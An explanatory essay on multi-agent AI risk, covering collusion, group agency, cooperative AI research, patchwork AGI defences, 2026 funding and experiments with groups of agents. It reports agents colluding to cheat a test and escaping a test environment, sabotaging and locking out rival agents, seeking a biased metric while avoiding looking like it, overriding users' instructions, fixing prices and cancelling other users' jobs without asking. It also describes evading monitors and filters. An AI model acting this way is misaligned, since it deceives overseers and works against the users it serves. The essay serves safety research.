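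Training may be making the problem worse. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026) points out that companies deliberately train agents to coordinate on programming jobs too big for any one of them. Wanted and unwanted cooperation use the same abilities, so it is hard to train agents in one and not the other. The essay recommends studying agents' inclination to collude separately from their ability to do so. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents cooperated to cheat on a test. The essay argues that they were extremely inclined to collude and that nobody had made it difficult, though very simple precautions could have stopped them.

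### Copies of the same model

Agents that come from the same model may not need to bargain with each other. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that most advanced AIs would be very similar, even if many organisations used them and progress was slow. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use a copy of somebody else's. The few that train their own will probably imitate what has worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which may have the same faults.

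If Hubinger is right, nearly all AIs will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned, so people can't count on aligned ones to restrain misaligned ones. Misaligned AIs with the same goals could also all wait for the best moment to act, so people might get no warning from an early failure. Aligning the first advanced model would then be crucial. This was MIRI's old priority, but Hubinger reached it without assuming a fast takeoff or a single winner.

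One reader objected that companies would start from similar algorithms but train their systems further on very different data, which could affect how well aligned each one was. Hubinger thought this extra training would mostly tell a general model which task to do, without changing its underlying goal. The reader also thought there would probably be some warning, since early systems might try to deceive people and do it badly. The agents that cheated in July 2026 cooperated on a large scale and people still found out, which supports the reader's point about warning.

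The reader's best objection was that similar minds can have opposing interests, as copies of one model do when they compete for the same computer time. If a landlord and a tenant use copies of the same model to negotiate the rent, whether the copies conspire against their clients depends on whether training has given them a further shared goal, such as helping other copies of themselves. Having the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) makes such a goal more likely and helps the copies predict each other, but it doesn't guarantee that they share a goal.

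Copies of a model are much more certain to share mistakes. Suppose a model overlooks a certain kind of flaw in 10% of designs. Two independent reviewers with that error rate would both miss the flaw in 1% of designs, but two copies with exactly the same blind spots would both miss it in 10%, even without colluding. Drexler therefore said that designers sometimes have to treat any number of copies as one source of information. Using models from several companies should help, though less than it might seem, because the companies train them on much of the same text. Researchers can already measure how often different models fail on the same cases without first settling any questions about superintelligence.

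### One system as many

Other researchers have argued the reverse, that a single powerful AI may already be a group. Ngo, for example, argued in 2020 that chimpanzees lost control of their future to millions of humans who had accumulated knowledge over many generations, not to one brilliant human. On his argument, anyone who trains an AGI will similarly want to run many copies and have them share what they learn, and the whole collection may be a better candidate for "the AGI" than any one copy.

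Ngo compared a collective of AI systems with a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work. The collective might be easier to understand, because its members have to communicate in a common language. It could also reorganise itself more easily, since changing the rules of a debate is simpler than redesigning a brain. But it could be harder to retrain, because if the group does badly while one member is learning a new skill, the lower reward may teach that member to stop trying. Ngo expected the collective to be less goal-directed overall, because its members might pursue different goals, but noted that competition between them could push the whole group towards something dangerous. He had no firm view on which was safer, and thought it depended mostly on how people trained the members.

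The messages may be harder to read than Ngo hoped. Limiting how much the members can send each other encourages them to focus on what matters, but also to compress it. A reader pointed out that perfectly compressed text looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code.

If a collective can be an agent, it matters how its members' views become the view of the whole. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this for human organisations in *Group Agency* (2011). For example, three AI reviewers might have to approve a drug if it is both effective and safe, and reject it otherwise.

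| | Is it effective? | Is it safe? | Should we approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but one majority thinks the drug is effective, another thinks it is safe, and a third wants to reject it. To act as a rational agent, the committee needs a rule for such cases. It could vote only on effectiveness and safety, and let those results determine whether it approves the drug. It would then approve a drug that two of its three members would reject. Someone who tested each reviewer separately without knowing the rule couldn't predict this decision. So if future AIs are collectives, safety researchers will have to study their decision procedures as well as their members.

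Ngo has since applied the idea to individual agents, calling it "coalitional agency". On this view, a mind is a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals, which is closer to Minsky's society of mind than to a unified optimiser. Such a coalition can't safely make decisions by taking a simple weighted average of the values its members report, because they would have a reason to exaggerate. In the example of the mine, if the second AI gets away with claiming that its favourite outcome is worth 12 instead of 10, the average for that outcome rises from 5 to 6, and the outcome wins without a coin toss. To be stable, the coalition would need rules that give its members a reason to be honest. Work on aligning such a mind would therefore have a lot in common with work on institutions, even if only one AI existed.

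There is some evidence of debate inside real models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Junsol Kim and colleagues examined the reasoning that models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out before they answer. It often reads like a conversation between people with different views who question and correct each other, much more so than the output of models without the same training in reasoning. When the researchers rewarded simpler models only for correct answers, those models also began to write more conversationally.

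This shows that something like a debate can help one model think. It is much weaker evidence that the model contains agents with separate interests, because all the voices use the same weights and training rewards them together for the final answer. For safety research, the more immediate benefit is that people can read the debate and see which objections the model considered and dismissed. They will lose that benefit if further training teaches models to compress their reasoning into a form people can't follow.

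## What does research on multi-agent risk ask, and who set it going?

The arguments about merging, collusion and competition came mostly from people thinking about superintelligence, but the research programme that now studies groups of AI agents has different origins. Some of its founders trained agents to play games together, others feared wars between AIs, and few came from agent foundations.

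### Apples and wolves

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player makes a single choice: cooperate or defect. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied agents that have to learn how to cooperate or be selfish through a series of small actions. DeepMind was already famous for systems that learn games by trial and error.

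They began with a standard definition of a social dilemma. Let R be what each player gets if both cooperate, and P what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S. The game is a dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

Players may defect out of greed when T is above R, and out of fear when P is above S. In the safety-testing example, R is 3, P is 1, T is 5 and S is 0, so the companies have both reasons to defect. Leibo and colleagues applied the same conditions to games that last a thousand steps, comparing the long-run payoffs of whole strategies.

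In one of their games, Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only benefit is having the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful. In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt the same prey, and both get a reward if they are close together when it is caught. They hunted together more when the reward for doing so was larger.

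Both games have the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, yet the same change to the set-up could make cooperation more likely in one and less likely in the other. The table therefore leaves out something important about agents that learn.

Leibo and colleagues presented the games as models of real-world social dilemmas. They wanted to know "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule", a reasonable question whether or not anyone builds AGI.

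### Fear of conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk took up this research because it wants to reduce the risk that advanced AI will lead to astronomical amounts of suffering, and it thinks much of that suffering could come from conflict. An AI might, for example, threaten to do something terrible to get its way, and then carry out the threat.

In his 2020 agenda for the Center, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton looks for ways to prevent conflict between very powerful AI systems. He draws on international relations, game theory and decision theory, among other fields. One topic is why rational opponents fight at all, when fighting destroys things they could have divided. The version from the Effective Altruism Foundation includes the case of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to grow weaker.

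Suppose two AIs have to divide a resource that will be worth 100 next year, and a fight at any time would destroy 20 of that. The first AI is stronger today and would win 75% of the time, so fighting now is worth 60 to it. By next year the second AI will be stronger and will have the 75% chance. The second AI could then get 60 by fighting, and the first would have to settle for 40 at most, so the first AI attacks now.

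Both AIs would have preferred to agree on 65 for the first and 35 for the second, which expects only 20 from a war today. The second AI would gladly promise this, but next year it will have a reason to break the promise. They fight because the second AI can't commit to keeping its promise, not because either is bluffing or mistaken about the other's strength.

This fear applies only if there are at least two powerful agents, so it belongs with the multipolar picture. But the agenda leaves open whether spreading power more widely makes conflict more likely, because research on relations between states gives no simple answer.

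### The cooperative AI agenda

A new field, cooperative AI, combined the two groups' interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed that AI researchers study how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, including two who had worked on the apple and wolf experiments. Allan Dafoe was a colleague of Bostrom and Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute.

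They sorted the necessary abilities under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Suppose a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another car will make room only if the first keeps moving across instead of staying in the second car's lane. The second car has to understand what the first is trying to do, and the first has to signal its plan and make its promise to keep moving believable. An institution, such as a charge for driving at busy times, could reduce the traffic.

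Dafoe and colleagues call this "horizontal" coordination because it involves several principals and everyone's preferences count. Alignment is "vertical" because it concerns one principal and the machine that serves it. Cooperative AI researchers mostly take the agents' preferences as given and study what the agents can achieve together. An AI perfectly aligned with its principal has no conflict of interest with them, so the two are an unusually easy case of cooperation.

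Dafoe and colleagues also thought that researchers had been studying the wrong games. With two players and two options each, there are 144 ways to rank the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. But AI's famous victories were in games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In machine learning papers, around 10–15% of citations of multi-agent work were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Dafoe and colleagues think this is partly because two-player games of this kind are much easier to solve. Tractability therefore influenced research on many agents too, well before anybody asked whether that research would help with AGI.

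The agenda warns that skills that help agents cooperate can also help them exclude or coerce others. If the second AI in the preventive war example could bind its future self, it could prevent the war, but it could also commit to destroying the whole resource unless it got 90.

The Cooperative AI Foundation started in May 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's prospective trustees included Dafoe and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the funder's aims include reducing existential risks from conflict, and it has also funded the Center on Long-Term Risk. So people worried about conflict funded the main institution of a new field that took many of its methods from multi-agent learning.

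Research on multi-agent risk never fully separated from agent foundations. Clifton's agenda includes decision theory, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant went to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, whose aim was to develop game theory suited to advanced AI agents. The Foundation's *Announcements* put the grant at $500,000, and the Swiss funder added another $3 million. MIRI's work on programs that read each other's code would fit easily into the laboratory's research.

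### Three ways for a group to fail

By 2025 the field was large enough to need an overview, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote one for the Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The report has more than 40 authors, including Clifton, Conitzer and three of the people behind the cooperative AI agenda. It distinguishes three kinds of failure according to the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

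Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal and still fail to cooperate. For example, two self-driving cars from different makers might meet where the road is too narrow for both. One is designed to give way to whoever is going uphill, and the other to the larger vehicle. Each rule works among cars from the same maker, but this pair may both wait or both go. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out in a summary that such cars have to agree on the spot without having trained together.

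In a conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have suited them both. Say a buyer would pay up to £320,000 for a house and the seller would accept as little as £300,000. Each uses an AI to negotiate, both AIs bluff about their clients' limits, and the sale falls through.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that were meant to compete. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without sending each other messages.

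Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of these failures.

| Risk factor | How it can lead to harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents bluff, or can't prove that they are telling the truth |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training or customers favour agents with bad dispositions |
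| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another and set off feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can make believable threats |
| Emergent agency | A group develops goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once, or one compromised agent infects others |

Network effects are the easiest to underestimate, because a difference that would hardly matter to someone testing a single agent can determine whether a false report dies out or keeps spreading. Suppose every agent that believes a false report passes it on to ten others, and each of those has a 9% chance of believing it. Each believer then creates 0.9 new ones on average, and about 10 agents believe the report before it dies out. If the chance is 9.9%, about 100 do. At 11%, each believer creates 1.1 new ones on average,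 and the report can spread through the entire network.

Rules that are sensible on their own can be destabilising when they interact. One bookseller's agent always charges 1% less than its rival, to attract customers. The rival has a better reputation, so its agent always charges 25% more than the first. Each round of updates raises the price by about 24%. After 20 rounds, a £20 book costs about £1,400.

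Safety filters usually check one agent at a time, which creates a security problem. A criminal can split a forbidden job into parts that look harmless and give each part to a different agent. Every part gets through because no filter checks the whole job.

Hammond and colleagues give two reasons why researchers had neglected these risks. Groups of advanced agents were still rare, and most of them worked in controlled places such as automated warehouses. Researchers also didn't yet know how to make even one advanced AI safe, and adding more agents makes that problem harder. Both reasons could hold even if no researcher believed in a singleton. Interest was still limited when Soto (2024), in *The need for multi-agent experiments*, called for experiments resembling a whole society of AIs. He described this as his main difference from the average safety researcher.

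In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) criticize the 2025 report and an earlier taxonomy of their own for listing risks without helping engineers predict which will occur. They want researchers to write down the exact rules by which agents interact, simulate those rules to see whether they produce the failure being studied, and then change them one at a time. To study herding, for example, they built a small social network for AI agents and separately varied how many likes a news item had and where it appeared in the feed.

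The method works better for AI than for people, because designers can choose what each agent sees and remembers, and which one moves first. But rules that cause herding in a simulation may not cause it on real platforms. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and the last stage of their method is a comparison with real deployments.

### Patchwork AGI

Most items on the 2025 list would matter even if AI stopped improving. *Distributional AGI Safety*, from December 2025, makes the bolder claim that a network of agents could become generally intelligent before any single agent did. Tomašev and colleagues call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

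They give the example of a financial report. One agent plans the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the calculations, and the first then writes the report. None of the four could have produced it alone. If enough agents could find and hire each other like this, the network's abilities might become general, perhaps suddenly when somebody introduced a better way of assigning the work. Shared technical standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, make it easier for agents to use each other's skills. There might be no testing for AGI, because nobody would have set out to build one.

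The economic argument is that the best models cost too much for most jobs. Suppose a leading model costs $1 a task, and a specialist model costs 5 cents and can handle 80% of tasks. A business could use a router, a program that sends each task to the cheapest model able to do it, and pay 24 cents a task on average. Businesses therefore have good reason to combine many models this way.

This is a good argument for a varied market, but it doesn't support the hypothesis very well. The remaining 20% of tasks still go to the expensive model. If that model could also do the other 80%, the network contains a general system, and users just send it fewer tasks to save money. Prices affect which AI people use most, but the hypothesis is about which kind becomes general first.

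Events since then have favoured single models. Tomašev and colleagues supported their claim by noting that no model came close to having all human abilities, and that most could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. In late 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The large agent teams that companies run also tend to be copies of one general model, not specialists with complementary skills. A patchwork could still come first if single models remain weak at a few things that other systems do well, such as handling physical objects, but the gaps a network would have to fill are much smaller than they were.

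The proposed safeguards could be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework would also help manage several AGIs that interact with one another, and a team of very capable copies may need at least as much supervision as a team of mediocre specialists.

A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise, because there might be no single system to test and no clear moment when it arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. A team may beat its best member only because it uses more computing power, so testers would have to give that member the same resources before concluding that the ability belonged to the group. Monitors could also look for groups of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information and start to work as a permanent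 core.

The patchwork might also include people. If agents set the objectives and hired humans for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose putting the agents in a controlled market and protecting it in four ways. The last column lists some of the difficulties they acknowledge.

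| Layer | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Identities tied to legal owners, deposits, automatic halts when activity becomes too volatile | Every useful connection to the outside world is also a possible way out |
| Safety of each agent | Tests before entry, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox for every agent | Safer agents may be slower and dearer, and so lose business |
| Monitoring | Human overseers, constant attacks by testers, searches for a developing core | Agents may learn to stay just below whatever sets off an alarm |
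| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated computing power | Agents may move to countries with weaker rules |

An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. The market could therefore charge for each entry according to how closely it resembles what is already there. An agent whose text was 95% redundant would pay far more than one that added something new.

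Deposits are another way to make agents pay for harm. Before taking on a risky job, an agent would hand over a sum that it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating gains an agent $100 and the overseer catches 20% of cheats, the deposit must exceed $500 to make cheating unprofitable. A large company could afford that, but it may keep honest small ones out. If the overseer caught 50% of cheats, the deposit would only have to exceed $200.

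The four layers, like a group of AI checkers, work well together only if they fail for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues describe how all four could fail at once if powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, took over the central system that issues identities and enforces the rules. Decentralising that system would make it harder to capture but also harder to use in an emergency.

They also want to separate the market from the open internet, with controlled gateways in between. That would have been easier before companies released personal agents that browse the web and spend their users' money. Governments and companies could still introduce identities, deposits and automatic halts on existing platforms, but moving millions of agents into a sandbox seems much less realistic.

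### Why the money came in 2026

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. Researchers could apply for up to $1 million over one or two years. Google DeepMind's partners include Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, the British agency that also funds Safeguarded AI. The announcement describes the previous decade's work as focused on individual models.

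That sum is modest for a new field, but not for safety grants. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023 to support many kinds of safety research, has a little over $10 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

ARIA is spending far more on its own programme, Scaling Trust, which has a budget of nearly £50 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* include tools for secure dealings between agents, watermarks hidden in the movements of robots, and models that produce a checkable proof with each answer. The programme also runs a competition in which agents have to work under attack. The programme's purpose is partly commercial, since people will get more use out of agents that can safely make deals for them.

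*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences' funding call, names three inspirations: *Distributional AGI Safety*, the 2025 report on multi-agent risks, and ARIA's case for Scaling Trust. It traces the ideas back through Dafoe, Clifton, Critch and Krueger, and Drexler to Minsky. This is good evidence that the society picture helped determine what Schmidt Sciences chose to fund. But that picture had been available for decades, and Drexler's report was seven years old, so they don't explain why the money came in 2026. The agents that companies are now deploying seem to be the reason. The call begins with them, and its stated aim is to fill the gaps that market forces will leave.

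The historian Jill Lepore (2026) recounts in *Is A.I. Above the Law?* how hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment together that summer and did things that would probably have been felonies if humans had done them. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." The incident drew public attention and led to calls for slower development and faster legislation. It was vivid evidence that groups of agents can be dangerous, but these agents all worked for OpenAI, while the funding call is mainly about agents that belong to many different owners.

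In November, Bariach and Law (2026) described that second problem for general readers in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, published in the magazine *Noema*. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. The next time, more captains may ignore the warning. Hendrycks had argued that badly behaved agents could spread by outcompeting the rest, but in this story well-behaved agents may also start behaving badly.

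Bariach and Law want researchers to work as seriously on the conditions in which agents interact as on aligning each family of models. They compare the agents' situation to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where people live in constant strife because no common power keeps order. They also contrast complex systems with "singletons", meaning individual classes of AI systems. Hobbes's remedy, a single sovereign above everybody else, is a singleton in Bostrom's sense of the word.

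### Old questions and new ones

Many of the questions in the 2026 call are older than the agents it is about.

| Question in the call | Older version | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| How can agents make binding promises without an enforcer? | Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code | Large models are unreadable, so they might delegate to smaller agents that others can check |
| When does a group become an agent with its own goals? | Drexler's worry about connected services, and List and Pettit's work on organisations | Definitions that researchers can apply to real networks without an impossible number of observations |
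| How can people detect collusion? | Drexler's conditions for preventing it | Finding messages that agents have hidden in ordinary text, when monitors see only part of the traffic |
| Will agents accept shutdown? | Corrigibility in a single agent | Whether agents will work together to prevent it |
| How can an agent earn a reputation? | Reputation among people and firms | Agents that owners can copy, merge, modify or delete |

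Reputation has changed the most. If a platform bans an agent for fraud, its owner can delete it and start an identical one under another name. Tying the agent's identity to its owner solves this, but an owner may run a thousand copies with different instructions and tools, so one copy's good record may reveal little about another. People's records don't perfectly predict their behaviour either, but a person can't be in a thousand places at once, following different instructions in each.

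Another new question is how risk changes as a population of agents grows. The call covers "phase transitions", which are sudden changes like water freezing. For example, a network that is stable with a thousand agents might become volatile with ten thousand. Theorists have long known that this can happen in simple models. Nobody knows where the thresholds are for agents built on today's language models, or whether every kind of failure has one.

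The fear that motivated the funding of the Cooperative AI Foundation has a smaller place in the new agenda. Threats appear in the 2026 call mainly as one danger of letting agents make commitments, while much more of the text concerns collusion, security and cascading failures. This may be sensible, because researchers can study cascades with existing agents but can't easily test a war between superintelligences. The Foundation still funds work on the subject, including a recent grant to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to measure how good AI systems are at coercion.

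The funders give the highest priority to building realistic environments for testing all this. Earlier studies mostly used simple games or simulated societies, and the funders want populations of leading models that interact for long periods with real tools, memories and budgets. Such tests are expensive, so one suggestion is to train small, cheap models to imitate the large ones. Researchers would then have to show that a group of imitations fails in the same way as a group of originals, since an imitation that matches its original 99% of the time might still miss the rare response that starts a cascade.

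## What have experiments with groups of AI agents found?

Researchers have already run smaller tests of this kind, with two to several hundred agents. The most useful ones also run the same model alone on the same work, because a bad result from ten agents is little evidence of a problem with groups if one agent would have done just as badly.

### Finding bugs together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers the widest range of situations. In one test, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic gave independent agents separate parts of the code to search.

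With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21. But the coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. The independent agents also had instructions to look in the core code, and about half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were outside it.

| | Tokens used | Flaws found | Flaws per million tokens |
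|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 6.5 million | 21 | 3.2 |
| Coordinating agents, all code | 27 million | 266 | 9.9 |
| Coordinating agents, core code only | 27 million | About 133 | About 4.9 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the core code, although the last row also includes tokens that the group spent searching elsewhere. The group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found and missed the other 9.

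The coordinating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They could also search wherever they liked, which may explain as much of their success as the forum does. Giving the independent agents the same freedom would help separate the two effects.

### Building on each other's work

When agents hunt for bugs, one agent's miss has little effect on another agent's work. Anthropic also tested a task in which agents depend on each other, asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

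The models failed to coordinate in different ways. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few were accepted, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent stuck to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both worked on the same files and got their changes accepted.

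*CooperBench* (2026), a set of 652 programming tasks, allows a cleaner comparison because it gives a single agent the same total workload as a pair. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. The pairs used up to a fifth of their budget on messages, which reduced conflicts between their changes but didn't make them succeed more often. These models are more than a year old, so the 25% figure is probably out of date.

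### Facts that only one agent knows

Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three good things about Ann, and each knows one good thing about Ben that the others don't. Together they know four good things about Ben and three about Ann, but at the start each agent knows three about Ann and only one about Ben. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups are bad at it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

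Anthropic ran 400 of these decisions with each model. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. Groups of four running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice.

A model can score nearly perfectly alone and worse than chance in a group, which is the clearest example of a failure that tests of single models miss.

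Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, trusting a source too much. An agent had to make a series of decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could in principle work out which scout was lying. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

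Telling agents to trust each other more would help an agent that alone knows something important, but it would also help an agent that lies. People manage this tradeoff partly through reputations and courts, which agents mostly lack.

### A separate agent for each person

In most of these tests the agents had a common aim. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead tested agents serving users with competing demands. They built four simulated environments with 77 scenarios, usually ran each scenario 20 times, and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The users always wanted more than the shared resource could provide. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users, while in others each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

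The coordinator did better in all four environments. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of them. The first two rows show how much of the best achievable value the agents obtained, and the third shows how often they booked an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient they displaced.

| What the users shared | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
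|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the computing environment, many agents did nothing. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted at some point, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did, or fewer than two agents. No agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. When it was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. In the software queue, it was enough to tell the agents the order of priority and, for Sonnet 5, to drop the last change.

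The OpenAI and Alibaba models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who trained agents only on the group's score might teach them to interfere with other users' work.

In the clinic, by contrast, urgent patients needed appointments that day, which meant moving someone else, but the agents often offered them a later date or a place on a waiting list. Better communication wasn't the main solution. When each patient's details arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, at least one agent eventually had all the facts in 80% of cases. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% of the time with them, though both could read shared notes about patients.

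Giving the agents firm instructions, including one to book urgent patients the same day, raised their success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. This suggests that much of the original failure came from agents not knowing how firmly the clinic wanted them to act. These scores were well above the coordinator's, but the coordinator didn't have the instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is better.

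In the last environment, groups ordered food or booked trips, and one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams. Other users' agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see the message only 47–67% of the time when it ordered.

Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Claude runs to compare remedies. Trying again without changes succeeded in 45.5% of the runs for Opus 5 and 30.3% for Sonnet 5. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised those rates to 73.1% and 62.3%. Letting only a lead agent place the order, an approach that had been very useful for the computing budget, did no better than trying again when the problem was unread messages.

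The coordinator sees everyone's information and can decide whose request gives way, which real users may not want to allow. Friends ordering dinner might accept that, but two companies bidding for the same contract would not. *Worse Together* therefore measures how much worse the results are with separate agents, without showing that a single agent could replace them. Seventy-four of the scenarios are being released as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

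### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic based its harshest test on a situation it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out, or never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. In many successful runs across models, the agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to intervene.

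The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace with them. Anthropic concluded that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action sooner.

Some Mythos 5 agents settled which language to use by holding a tournament to see which produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents had decided among themselves whose orders to follow, when the users might have preferred to be asked which language they wanted.

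### Prices and names

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a market where each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel to talk in, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One explained that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

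Collusion can be measured by how far prices are above the competitive level. Matching prices alone don't prove it, since competing sellers of the same product also tend to charge the same amount. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far prices exceeded the competitive level with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The agents couldn't send each other messages. A "patient" agent was instructed to maximise profit over a long period, and a "myopic" one only over the near future.

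| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one a smaller model | 21% |

Most of this supports Drexler's view that collusion is fragile when agents differ. But a difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller also raised prices, though the agents took longer to reach them. Keppo and colleagues found no lasting collusion among five sellers, while Anthropic saw it in markets of three to eight, so the number of sellers needed to prevent collusion may depend on the model and the market's rules.

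Agents can also converge on something harmless. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents repeatedly paired off and tried to choose the same name from a list. Populations settled on one name without central control. When the choice was between Q and M, they chose M in all 40 runs. When it was between F and J, they chose F in 24 of 40, which could easily be chance. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, such a population can have a preference even if its members show none when tested individually. A preference for M is harmless, but the same process could settle which supplier the agents all buy from.

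Anthropic saw many agents make the same choice without negotiating. In one early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. This tendency caused problems when agents shared a job queue and had no way to coordinate. They all tried to get in by sending requests extremely often. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, about one for every 20,000 requests.

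### Shared resources

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used three games in which selfish choices hurt the group. They asked small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write strategies and turn them into code. Half the strategies were selfish and half were meant to benefit everyone. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was doing best.

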